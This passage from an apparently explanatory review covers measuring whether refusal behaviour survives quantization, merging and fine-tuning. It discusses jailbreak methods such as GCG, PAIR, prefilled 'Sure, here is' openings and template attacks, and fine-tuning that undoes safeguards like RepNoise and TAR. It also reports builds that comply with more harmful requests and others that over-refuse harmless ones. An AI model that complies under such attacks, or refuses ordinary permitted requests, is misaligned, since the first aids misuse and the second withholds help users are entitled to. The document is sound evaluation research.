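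The human labels are good evidence that the shift is real, but weak evidence about its size. Of the 19.4 points, only 4.4 come from the 101 pairs where the judge's labels differed. The remaining 15 are extrapolated from the 50 sampled pairs. In the largest group, 25 pairs represent 393 prompts, so changing the label on one reply would move the estimate by 2.8 points.

The human labels are also less reliable because the study's author was the only annotator and saw both replies to a prompt side by side. For two of the three models, agreement between the judge and the human labels fell below the plan's threshold. Llama and Qwen3-4B both passed the equivalence test with the judge's labels, but neither passed with the human labels, which gave intervals of about −9 to +11 points for Llama and −11 to 0 for Qwen3-4B.

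The free-start results show why held-out prompts matter. On the 200 prompts used for development, Llama's 4-bit build complied 14.5 percentage points less often than the original, and Qwen3-4B's complied 10.0 points more often. On the 400 new prompts, Llama's drop was 10.3 points and Qwen3-4B's rise was 3.8. Effects singled out for their size tend to shrink when remeasured. Llama's drop, part of the general reluctance described earlier, was still highly significant on the new prompts, with 54 changes towards refusal and 13 towards compliance.

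The shift in Qwen3-4B was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Such corrections matter in audits of many builds because 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm, even when none of the builds has changed.

The two kinds of test could lead an auditor to opposite conclusions about the same files. An auditor who used only the forced start would approve Llama's 4-bit build and worry about Qwen2.5-3B's. To find out why the results differ, Kaya made the models begin their replies to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is". Llama's shift fell to −1.3 points, which suggests that rounding had mainly affected how it opens a reply. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant shift on these prompts, so its result may depend on the prompts as well as the opening.

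In the same study, the Q4_K_M format shifted neither model significantly in the one setting tested for each. For Llama, the shift was 2.5 points towards compliance, with 11.5% churn. On 400 prompts, the formula above gives a 90% interval from about −0.3 to +5.3. The upper end is slightly past the 5-point margin, so the lack of a significant shift is reassuring but does not establish equivalence.

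### Does any disturbance of the same size have this effect?

A paired test can show that a build changed, but not whether the change is specific to quantization. Refusal in Qwen2.5-3B might be so fragile that any small disturbance to the weights makes the model more compliant. Kaya tested this by disturbing the weights as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in different patterns.

In the earlier quantization example, rounding changed the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04 by 0, +0.01, −0.02 and −0.04. A mirrored build subtracts these errors instead of adding them. A shuffled build adds the same errors to different weights, and a random build replaces them with noise of the same overall size. Scaled builds add half or twice the real errors.

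| Build | Example weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | 0.70, −0.32, 0.14, 0.08 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled | 0.68, −0.31, 0.08, 0.05 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three random | (noise) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | 0.70, −0.305, 0.11, 0.02 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
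| Twice the error | 0.70, −0.29, 0.08, −0.04 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and random builds averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama. Both averages are compatible with zero, so neither model seems to respond to every disturbance in the same direction. Each model's shift also grew steadily with the size of the real error, and the estimated shift changed sign when the error was reversed. Neither result with the reversed error is significant by itself, but both differ clearly from the results with the real error.

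Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific pattern of the rounding error. This seems right, but it doesn't show that rounding is more harmful than other disturbances of the same size. The intervals describe uncertainty about the prompts, and six builds give only a rough estimate of how much disturbances vary. Llama's six control shifts have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real build's −10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their average and could be a fairly unlucky draw from the same distribution. The three shuffled builds alone averaged −4.8, almost half of the real shift, so part of Llama's change may come from the sizes of the errors within each group of weights rather than their exact arrangement.

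This uncertainty matters less than it might seem for a retention claim, because such a claim concerns one particular build. The controls are more useful for explaining why audits disagree, since every build has its own rounding error. For example, AWQ shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 4.8 points in the forced start but did not significantly shift Llama in the free start.

The half-error build of Llama complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 points less often than the original did. It predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the change.

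These results come from three small models by two developers, and the controls cover only two combinations of model and test. The models always output the most likely next token, whereas deployed chatbots usually sample. The study is a good template for testing a build, but readers can't use the shifts it measured to predict what 4-bit quantization will do to another model.

### Seeds, temperature and the judge

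Sampling alone changes many labels. Kaya ran the original Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B twice at a temperature of 0.7, and the labels differed between runs on 15.1% and 18.9% of the forced-start prompts, respectively. When one of the two runs used the 4-bit build instead, the labels differed on 18.1% and 19.4%. Most of these differences would therefore have appeared without quantization.

*The Instability of Safety* also tested four models on 876 direct harmful requests, running each request at four temperatures with five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 settings. This is partly because there were three labels: refusal, partial compliance and compliance. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduced the average from 24.9% to 11.4%. Instability also varied widely by topic. When requests were grouped by keyword, 89% of the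 copyright requests were unstable, but none of the self-harm requests were.

At temperature 0, where the seed should not matter, labels still changed on 5% to 12% of prompts. Some of these changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labeled the replies inconsistently for nine of those prompts. For Llama, this happened for only one of 643 such prompts. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed, so researchers should run judges at temperature 0 and check that they label identical text consistently.

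At a temperature of 1.0, a single reply from Llama matched the majority label of five replies 90.3% of the time, and the majority label of three replies matched it 94.8% of the time. The paper recommends taking more replies at higher temperatures, which makes sense for learning how a model handles a particular request. For estimating a net shift, adding new prompts is usually a better use of the same effort, because it reduces the noise from sampling and also covers more kinds of request.

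When the prompt list is fixed, sampling more replies per prompt can narrow the interval. Suppose a comparison on 200 prompts has 20% churn, all of it from sampling. The 90% interval is ±5.2 points with one reply per prompt and ±2.6 points with four.

### Replies that depend on other users' requests

Servers usually process several requests together in a batch, which can affect the replies even at temperature 0. Abbas and colleagues found a strong effect in LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit option that rounds intermediate values as well as the weights. They ran six models on 500 multiple-choice questions and rearranged the batches. This changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the 8-bit answers, compared with at most 0.6% at 16 bits. In two of the models, rearranging the batches changed more answers than quantization did.

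Adding blank padding to a single question, as software does to make the items in a batch equally long, changed 2.2% to 5.6% of answers at 8-bit precision. This seems to happen because the shape of the batch slightly alters the intermediate values, and rounding them to 8 bits makes some of those differences much larger. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the intermediate values at 16 bits. NF4, a 4-bit format that rounds only the weights, was almost unaffected.

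Refusals also changed when SmolLM2-1.7B answered the 520 AdvBench requests in two different orders. At 16 bits, 92% of the replies were identical and one refusal label changed. At 8 bits, 4% were identical and 35 labels changed, 15 in one direction and 20 in the other. The overall refusal rate therefore changed little, but an auditor examining individual "lost refusals" could easily have blamed quantization for changes caused by the batch order. The paper recommends processing prompts one at a time, or at least using the same batches and padding for both models.

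The same experiment shows why a null build needs checking. The 8-bit SmolLM2-1.7B refused more often than the 16-bit original, by 9.2 points in one order and 10.0 points in the other. This is a real shift, so that build could not serve as a null, even though 8-bit copies worked well as nulls for Kaya. The two studies used different 8-bit methods and models.

At 16 bits, batching seems to be a much smaller problem. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested three small models. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.14%, which at first suggested that refusals were particularly fragile. But a reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 genuine, which lowers the estimated rate to about 0.16%. In a larger test of 15 models, safety and capability labels changed about equally often,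 and the rate ranged from zero to 2.4% across models.

Kadadekar also reran 55 of the apparent changes. Of these, 22 appeared again with the standard version of vLLM, but none did with a setting that makes the calculation independent of the batch. Developers who can accept the slower calculation could use this setting to remove one source of noise from a comparison.

### When the method itself involves chance

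Fine-tuning adds another kind of variation, because training twice on the same data produces two different models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of ordinary instructions, using five random seeds for each combination, and tested the resulting models on 440 harmful requests. Every combination became more harmful on average, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, two Llama models that differed only in their seed complied with 73% and 82% of the requests.

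The researchers also ran a control similar to a null build. They kept the questions from the training data, replaced the answers with ones Llama had written itself, and trained Llama on the resulting pairs. Harmful compliance was much lower than after training on the human-written answers, so most of the damage seems to come from the new content or its format rather than the mechanics of training.

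Some quantization methods have a similar problem because they use a sample of text to decide how to round the model's weights. Singh compared GPTQ with AWQ in eight combinations of model and capability test, using five different samples from the same body of text. In five of the eight, the better method depended on the sample, so a paper that quantized the model only once with each method could have reported either ranking.

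Testing on more prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs. A paired test on thousands of prompts may show that one fine-tuned model is as safe as its original, but the next training run could turn out differently. The paired test is enough for a developer who plans to release only that model. To claim that a method preserves safety, researchers have to repeat the training and treat each run as one observation. Suppose the safety shifts from five runs have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The 90% interval for the average shift is then about ±3.3 points, so with a 5-point margin the method would pass only if its average shift were below about 1.7 points.

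## Jailbreak tests on modified models

Two models can refuse the same plain requests and still differ in how easily an attacker can get past their refusals. Jailbreak tests can reveal this difference, but researchers can tell whether an intervention caused it only if they attack the original model just as hard.

### Why plain requests can miss a loss

Refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* found that aligned models completed a harmful answer more than half the time when given enough of its opening.

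The paper's explanation is that people who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer, so the model is rarely trained to recover from one.

A static test records how a reply begins, but not how close the model came to beginning differently. Suppose a model can begin its reply with "I", which leads to a refusal, or "Sure", which leads to compliance. The log-odds of "I" over "Sure" are 6, where 0 means both are equally likely, and compression lowers them to 2. If the model always picks the most likely token, it still refuses every time, so the static test shows no change. A jailbreak that lowers the log-odds by 3 leaves the original model at 3, so it still refuses, but takes the compressed model to −1, so it complies.

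Models also differ in how strongly they suppress unsafe text after the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training with a staged version. Models trained with the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, and they better resisted attacks that supply the opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces shallow refusal to a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written, and suggests that this tendency also creates weaknesses beyond the opening.

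Attackers can also look for such weaknesses without gradient-based attacks such as GCG. Search-based attacks generate many variations of a prompt and keep developing the most promising ones. In attacks like PAIR, a second language model rewrites the requests, and reinforcement learning can train it to do this better. Multi-turn attacks build up to the harmful request over a conversation. Human testers work by trial and error and often try more imaginative approaches than automated attacks do. Template attacks are simpler and only wrap each request in wording that has worked before.

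### 120 merged models

SkillSafe-Bench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, applies both static tests and attacks to merged models. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and merged each with either a harmless mathematics skill or a public copy of the same model with its refusals removed. They used four merging methods and five strengths to make 120 models, and gave each model 400 plain HarmBench requests.

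That took minutes per model. GCG took about 3.5 minutes per request, so attacking all 120 models on all 400 requests would have taken roughly 2,800 GPU-hours. They instead attacked 18 of the merges, plus the three unmerged models, on a random sample of 50 requests. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) on those 50 requests for the mathematics merges, where λ is the strength of the merge:

| Model | Plain requests | Under GCG | Change from unmerged model, under GCG |
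|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmerged | 24% | 48% | |
| λ = 0.2 | 24% | 38% | −10 points |
| λ = 0.6 | 10% | 28% | −20 points |
| λ = 1.0 | 12% | 36% | −12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmerged | 20% | 22% | |
| λ = 0.2 | 8% | 6% | −16 points |
| λ = 0.6 | 6% | 12% | −10 points |
| λ = 1.0 | 4% | 10% | −12 points |
| Mistral-7B, unmerged | 50% | 50% | |
| λ = 0.2 | 54% | 58% | +8 points |
| λ = 0.6 | 64% | 54% | +4 points |
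| λ = 1.0 | 58% | 56% | +6 points |

At the two higher strengths, the Qwen and Llama merges all looked fairly safe on plain requests, with failure rates between 4% and 12%. Under GCG, the Qwen merges failed about three times as often as the Llama merges. When Ma and colleagues gave GCG five times as many steps, the rate for Qwen rose to 40%, while the rate for Llama stayed at 12%. PAIR, which was weaker in their set-up, also succeeded more often against Qwen (16%) than against Llama (8%). This is good evidence that a low failure rate on plain requests does not establish robustness to attacks.

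In six of the 21 attacked models, GCG had a lower success rate than the plain requests. A real attacker could try both, so a better measure would count a request as successful if either the plain version or the GCG version worked.

### Inherited and introduced fragility

Merging cannot be the main reason the Qwen merges kept their ordinary refusals but were fragile under attack, because the unmerged Qwen model was fragile too. GCG doubled its ASR from 24% to 48%, and all three mathematics merges had lower rates than that under attack. Ma and colleagues also say that the fragility often comes from the base model.

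Their main statistic, the gap between a merged model's rates with and without the attack, doesn't separate what the model inherited from what the merge introduced. The Qwen merge at λ = 1.0 has a gap of 24 points, exactly the same as the unmerged model. For a retention claim, the relevant quantity is

introduced fragility = ASR of the changed build under attack − ASR of the original under attack

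which for this merge is 36 − 48, or −12 points. Their significance tests also compare each merge with itself, so a significant result shows that the attack worked, not that the merge made it work better.

Results were similar for the template attack, which succeeded on 76% of requests to the unmerged Qwen model, at least as often as on any of the mathematics merges. Gemma-2-9B complied with only 2% of plain requests both before and after merging, but with the templates it complied with 64% before and 60% after. It is also plausible that modified models more generally inherit vulnerability to jailbreaks, since *One Leak Away* (2025) found that jailbreaks developed on a pretrained model transfer particularly well to its own fine-tuned versions.

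Some results do point to damage from merging. At λ = 0.6, the mathematics skill raised Mistral's rate on all 400 plain requests from 48% to 65%, a change that a static test can detect. For Qwen2.5-14B, merging raised the rate under templates from 54% to 70%, although the GCG rate fell from 20% to 10%. The 16-point rise is a net change of eight requests. If only eight labels changed, chance would rarely explain the rise. If 18 changed, with 13 getting worse and five getting better, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.1. It therefore remains unclear whether merging sometimes removes robustness.

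Jailbreak tests can also hide damage if the model was already easy to jailbreak before the change. The merges with the refusal-removed copy illustrate this, since they should fail any reasonable retention test. At full strength, this merge raised Qwen's ASR on the 400 plain requests from 20% to 60%. Under GCG, ASR rose only from 48% to 58%, a difference of five requests out of 50. At λ = 0.6, the template attack succeeded on 72% of requests, slightly less than the 76% for the unmerged model. A developer who relied only on these attacks could have missed the deliberate removal of refusals, so a jailbreak test should accompany the plain-request test.

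### Copyright requests and the apparent safety gain

Across all 400 plain requests, the mathematics skill seemed to make two of the models safer. At λ = 0.6, Qwen's rate fell from 19.5% to about 10% and Llama's from 17% to about 8%. Ma and colleagues found that the drop came mostly from requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

When the requests were for copyrighted text, the study's two judges, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, both classified 21% of the replies as harmful. HarmBench's official copyright check, which measures whether a reply matches the protected text, flagged none. A judge may count invented song lyrics as compliance even though they reproduce no protected text.

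The same error probably explains much of why the Qwen and Llama merges also did better under attack than their unmerged models, so the negative numbers in the table are not good evidence that learning mathematics makes a model harder to jailbreak. The error does not explain the effect of the attack itself, because leaving out the 13 copyright requests in the sample of 50 increased the average gap between attacked and plain rates for the Qwen mathematics merges from 17 points to 25.

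The researchers also labeled 100 replies by hand. The two-judge rule matched their labels on 84%, a kappa of 0.66. The HarmBench classifier alone had a kappa of 0.78 and Llama Guard alone had 0.42, so adding the second judge made the labels less accurate overall. Qwen's merges still failed about three times as often as Llama's when the HarmBench classifier was the only judge. The audit pooled replies from different models and attacks, so it can't show whether the judges made more mistakes on merged models than on unmerged ones.

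### What equal effort means

A retention test has to attack both models with the same effort, because almost any model will eventually fail if the attacker can keep trying. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, the number used in one published attack. They also put 160 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature and without a jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Some papers compare a rate like this with the rate from a single try, which makes the repeated attack look more effective than it is. In a retention test, the same mistake would make the model that was attacked more times look less safe.

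Two models with the same attack success rate (ASR) on one try can have different rates after many tries. Suppose the original model always complies with 2% of requests and never with the others, while the modified model has a 2% chance of complying with any request on each try. Both have an ASR of 2% on one try, but after 50 tries per request the original's ASR is still 2% and the modified model's is 64%. If attackers can resample replies, the retention test needs to include repeated tries on both models.

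The details of the attack have to match as well. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with small differences in set-up that a careful researcher might not notice. The ASR was 85% with one common chat template and set of token filters, 77% with another, and 47% with no system message. For an 8-bit copy of the model, the ASR was 71%. The paper reports this as a 14-point drop from the 85% set-up, but the copy's set-up matched the one that gave 77% on the 16-bit model. The drop between matching set-ups was only 6 points, and the other 8 came from changing other settings.

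An attack may be weaker against one of the models even when the budget is identical. Many attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin with a fixed phrase such as "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues point out that a model that naturally agrees in other words is harder to attack this way and can look more robust than it is. Fine-tuning could easily change the words a model uses to agree to a request.

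Ma and colleagues give an example in their appendix that shows why a second kind of attack helps. They used two methods to repair a merged Qwen model that had lost refusals. GCG had an attack success rate of 24% on the copy repaired with SafeMERGE and 36% on the other copy. Template attacks had success rates of 74% and 76%. They concluded that SafeMERGE had probably made GCG's search harder without making the model more robust.

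The 12-point difference under GCG could also be due to chance. The labels differed on 18 of the 50 requests, a churn of 36%. By the formulas in the previous section, that much churn gives a 90% interval of about ±14 points. Showing equivalence within 5 points would take about 1,230 requests, three times the size of HarmBench's standard set. The study's 50-request comparisons therefore cannot establish that robustness was retained, even where the rates are close.

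An attacker may also look for inputs that affect only the changed model. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) chose an addition to the prompt that made Qwen3-4B and a 4-bit copy respond differently. Without the addition, the copy complied with 44.1% of 426 held-out requests and the original with 35.9%, a gap of 8.2 points. The addition widened the gap to 13.6 points, mostly because the original refused more often. The copy's compliance rate rose only to 46.2%. Measured with a keyword detector, the gap was 35 points, because many of the copy's replies sounded compliant but contained nothing harmful. The result shows that some inputs affect the two models differently, but it doesn't measure how much robustness quantization removes, since the input was selected to produce a difference.

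### How small changes altered conclusions about durable safeguards

Some defenses are meant to survive further changes to a model's weights, even when an attacker chooses those changes. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined two of these defenses in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise tries to replace a model's internal representations of harmful answers with noise. TAR tries to remove knowledge that could help someone build weapons and to stop fine-tuning from restoring it. Both had held up well in their original papers.

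The original test of RepNoise used the training examples in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them, ran each attack five times and kept everything else the same. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. For TAR, they repeated three fine-tuning attacks from the original paper, which had reported that two of them failed completely. They measured success by accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%. Each attack raised accuracy above 60% in at least one of five runs, close to the model's score before TAR.

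Replacing the original training code with a widely used library also generally made the attacks more reliable, as did a gentler start to training. An earlier version of TAR still had knowledge that the standard test missed, and finding it took no further training. When the researchers put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, instead of comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D, its accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45%.

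Averaging results can also hide a failure. TAR's main result was a mean over 28 attacks, most of them variations on the same method. Only two used LoRA, which the original paper had already found largely broke the defense. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The average is 27.5%, which makes the defense look almost completely successful, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that work.

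For this reason, Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result over several runs. This is right for a claim about security. But a test of whether safety survived a change must then use the same number of runs for the original and modified models, because the worst of ten runs will usually be worse than the worst of two.

The study covers only two defenses and acknowledges that such methods may still make attacks harder. But it found that fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behavior that RepNoise was meant to remove, which should worry developers with no bad intentions.

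### When adaptive attacks cost too much

Attacking two models properly takes a lot of compute. Beyer and colleagues estimate that even PAIR, one of the less compute-intensive methods, can require 60,000 forward passes (single runs of a model, each producing one token) for one request. A developer without that much compute can use a fixed set of jailbreak-style prompts, such as WildJailbreak. Each prompt needs only one reply from each model, so the developer can practically use hundreds of them and apply the paired tests from the previous section. Both models also get the same prompts and the same number of tries.

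A fixed set of jailbreak prompts can be effective. On one Qwen mathematics merge, a single public template succeeded on 74% of the 50 requests, compared with 28% for GCG at its smaller budget. Kaya's fixed prompts revealed a 10-point shift in a 4-bit Llama model. Fixed prompts are also a realistic threat, since many people who want to misuse a model will copy a jailbreak instead of developing one. The set should include prompts that the original model refuses only some of the time, because a set that it always refuses has the same weakness as plain requests.

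A fixed set of jailbreak prompts can't test whether someone could find new prompts that work better on the modified model. Developers may also have trained newer models to refuse well-known jailbreaks, which would make those models look more robust to new ones than they are. A developer who has used only a fixed set can claim that the modified model did no worse on those prompts, but not that it is as hard to jailbreak as the original.

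A weak adaptive attack has a similar limit. GCG never succeeded against the unmerged Gemma-2-9B, while the templates succeeded on 64% of the same requests. On Phi-4-mini, GCG was the stronger attack, with a success rate of 28% compared with 16% for the templates. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. A failed attack therefore puts no upper limit on how vulnerable a model is. Even if an attack fails on both the original and the changed build, they may not be equally robust, because both may be far more vulnerable than the attack revealed, and by different amounts.

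## Tests with harmless requests

A model can resist jailbreaks because it recognises harmful requests or because it refuses more of everything. Harmful prompts alone can't separate these explanations, since a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on them. Suppose a developer puts 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to a model and two changed builds:

| | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Difference |
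|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Build A | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Build B | 90% | 35% | 55 points |

Both builds look unchanged when tested only on harmful prompts. The last column is a simple measure of discrimination, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It is 100 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing.

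### Discrimination and willingness to refuse

The simple difference can also change when a model only becomes more willing to refuse. Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It treats the model as if it scored each request for harmfulness and refused when the score passed a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two bell curves overlap. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, then

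d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. The distance between the curves is d′, and c is the position of the threshold. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily.

The original model above has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. Build B has a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −0.45, so it is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and refuses more readily. If a third build refused 97% of harmful and 25% of harmless requests, the difference between its refusal rates would be only 72 points, but its d′ would still be 2.56 because only its threshold would have moved. Its users would get 15 more unnecessary refusals per 100 harmless requests than the original model's users, so d′ can't replace the two refusal rates. d′ also becomes unreliable when either rate is close to 0% or 100%.

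In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these formulas to 13 models, using requests from HarmBench and XSTest. They changed only the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The average c was 0.30 when the instructions prioritized refusing and 0.55 when they prioritized answering, and c was higher in the second case for all 13 models. Effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. Individual results for three of the models, all commercial, are rough because each is based on only 28 to 30 requests. Overall, though, the results show that refusal can rise without better discrimination, even when the weights stay the same. An auditor who gives the original and changed builds different system prompts could therefore mistake the effect of the prompts for that of the intervention.

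### Quantization results in both directions

Kaya tested over-refusal with XSTest's safe requests, which are plainly worded, and WildJailbreak's harmless ones, which read like jailbreaks. The table gives each original model's refusal rate and the change at 4 bits, in percentage points:

| Model | XSTest, original | XSTest, change | Jailbreak-style, original | Jailbreak-style, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
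| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% | −6.4 | 8.6% | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.2% | −0.4 | 9.5% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.6% | +1.2 | 21.0% | −8.6 |

The Llama build, which complied with 10.3 points fewer harmful jailbreaks, also refused more of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks. It newly refused 17 of them and stopped refusing five. XSTest showed no such increase. The evidence for an increase on the jailbreak-style requests is only suggestive, because Kaya had not planned the comparison in advance and did not correct it for multiple tests.

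If every reply that did not comply counts as a refusal, the build refused 65.2% of the harmful jailbreaks, up from 55.0%, and 15.2% of the harmless requests in the same style, up from 9.5%. A lower threshold for refusing explains both increases well, because c, which measures that threshold, fell from 0.59 to 0.32, while d′, which measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests, stayed at about 1.4. The difference between the two refusal rates rose from 45.5 to 50.0 points, which could be mistaken for better discrimination. With only 210 harmless prompts, the test can't rule out a modest change in d′.

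By contrast, Qwen3-4B seems to have become more compliant. Its 4-bit build refused fewer harmless requests written like jailbreaks and complied with 3.8 points more of the harmful ones, although the second change was not significant after correction. The choice of 4-bit format may also matter. Qwen2.5-3B's refusals on XSTest fell by 6.4 points in the default format and rose by 6.0 in MXFP4, but neither change was significant after correction.

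An average over several models can hide such changes completely. Abbas and colleagues found that their eight small models refused 18.6% of the safe XSTest prompts at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. Yet the rate changed significantly in four of the models:

| Model | Change in refusal of AdvBench requests | Change in refusal of safe XSTest requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +1.0 | +22.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.4 | +5.2 |
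| SmolLM2-360M | −9.8 | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.8 | −15.2 |

The four XSTest changes total only 5.2 points, or 0.65 when spread over eight models. Qwen2.5-0.5B is a real case of Build B because its refusal of harmful requests hardly changed, but it became much less useful.

Qwen2.5-1.5B's drop in over-refusal is harder to interpret, because it could be an improvement or part of a general loss of caution. The model refused 99.8% of the AdvBench requests before quantization, but those requests are so blunt that a less cautious model could easily still refuse them. XSTest's unsafe prompts, which contrast with the safe ones, would be a fairer comparison. Abbas and colleagues labelled the replies to those prompts but did not analyse them.

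A single classifier, WildGuard, labelled the XSTest responses, and people checked only eight of its labels, agreeing with seven. Labelling errors would have to differ greatly between the two precisions to create a 22-point change, but they could more easily explain the 5-point change in Llama-3.2-1B.

### Choosing and scoring harmless prompts

Harmless prompts, like harmful ones, can be too easy. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six current commercial models on prompts from ten public benchmarks, including XSTest. The models refused very few prompts from the classic over-refusal sets, which Jordan found close to saturated. XSTest still works for the small models above, but for a strong recent model it may miss a change that harder prompts would reveal.

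A safety classifier can also be the wrong tool for these tests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that Llama Guard should label the refusal of a harmless request "safe", because the refusal contains nothing harmful. A paper that scores every reply with such a classifier can't detect over-refusal, even if it includes harmless prompts, so it needs a tool that recognises refusals.

Gupta and Tanwisuth note that many evaluations count clarifying questions as refusals, while their own calculation of d′ does not. If an intervention makes a model ask clarifying questions more often, measured over-refusal will rise under the first method but may not under the second.

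### Merging a refusal specialist with a harm grader

Recognising harm can include grading how harmful a request is, as well as deciding whether to refuse it. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two specialist models from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a chat model with one billion parameters. One learned to grade medical prompts from CARES on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and the other learned from WildJailbreak to refuse harmful jailbreaks. The training settings were identical, but the grader had about 9,000 examples and the refusal specialist about 262,000.

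The researchers then merged the specialists with equal weights, using four methods. Linear merging averages the weights, and SLERP interpolates between them along a curve. The other two were TIES and DARE-TIES, which drops some updates at random before applying TIES. The first three columns below come from their results, with harmless requests expressed as refusals rather than compliance:

| Model | CARES accuracy | Refuses jailbreaks | Refuses harmless | Difference |
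|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 7.1% | 21.6 |
| Grader | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 26.2% | 61.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 19.0% | 62.1 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 19.5% | 61.7 |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 25.7% | 56.5 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 27.1% | 58.2 |

The merged models refused 81% to 85% of the jailbreaks but graded at most 12.9% of the CARES prompts correctly. They lost the ability to assign a medical prompt to one of four levels of harm, which is a different problem from over-refusal. They also refused more harmless requests than the base model, but so did the refusal specialist before merging, and three of the four merged models refused slightly fewer than the specialist.

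The merges also separated harmful from harmless jailbreak-style requests almost as well as the refusal specialist, and far better than the base model. The paper's conclusion that merging can "collapse safety recognition into broad refusal" is too strong, because the merges lost fine-grained recognition but mostly kept the simpler distinction needed for refusal.

CARES accuracy may partly measure whether a model answers in the expected form, so even the loss of fine-grained recognition is uncertain. Random guessing among four equally common levels would score 25%, so scores near zero suggest that the models often failed to give a valid grade. The untrained base model also scored near zero. Similarly, the grader's 0.8% refusal rate doesn't show that it helped attackers, since it may have replied to jailbreaks with a grade.

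Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss to the unequal sizes of the two updates. In every layer, the refusal update was four to five times as large as the grading update. The updates were almost at right angles (cosine similarity 0.011), so they were not simply cancelling each other out.

This explanation fits TIES well. Suppose refusal training raises a weight by 0.0020 and grading training lowers it by 0.0004. With only two models, TIES keeps the larger update and discards the smaller one. The refusal specialist's update was the larger one in 73.5% of these conflicts. The explanation is less complete for linear merging, which halves both updates whatever their size. Grading might fail when its update is halved, even without a competing update. Merging the grader with the unchanged base model would test this.

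Choudhary and colleagues tested whether the amount of training data was responsible. They retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples, which greatly reduced the number of large weight changes, and repeated the merges. Accuracy on CARES still did not exceed 10.5% with linear merging, SLERP or TIES. With DARE-TIES it rose to 20.0%, but refusal of jailbreaks fell to 29.2%. Unequal data therefore can't be the whole cause. The size of the updates is still a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it because the new specialist was also weaker at refusing. The researchers suggest scaling the original updates to equal size before merging, which would be a cleaner test.

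The study shows that a merge can keep most of one safety skill and lose another, and that testing only jailbreak refusals would have missed the loss. It covers one small model and one pair of skills, so it can't show how common the problem is.

### How a composite score can hide a loss

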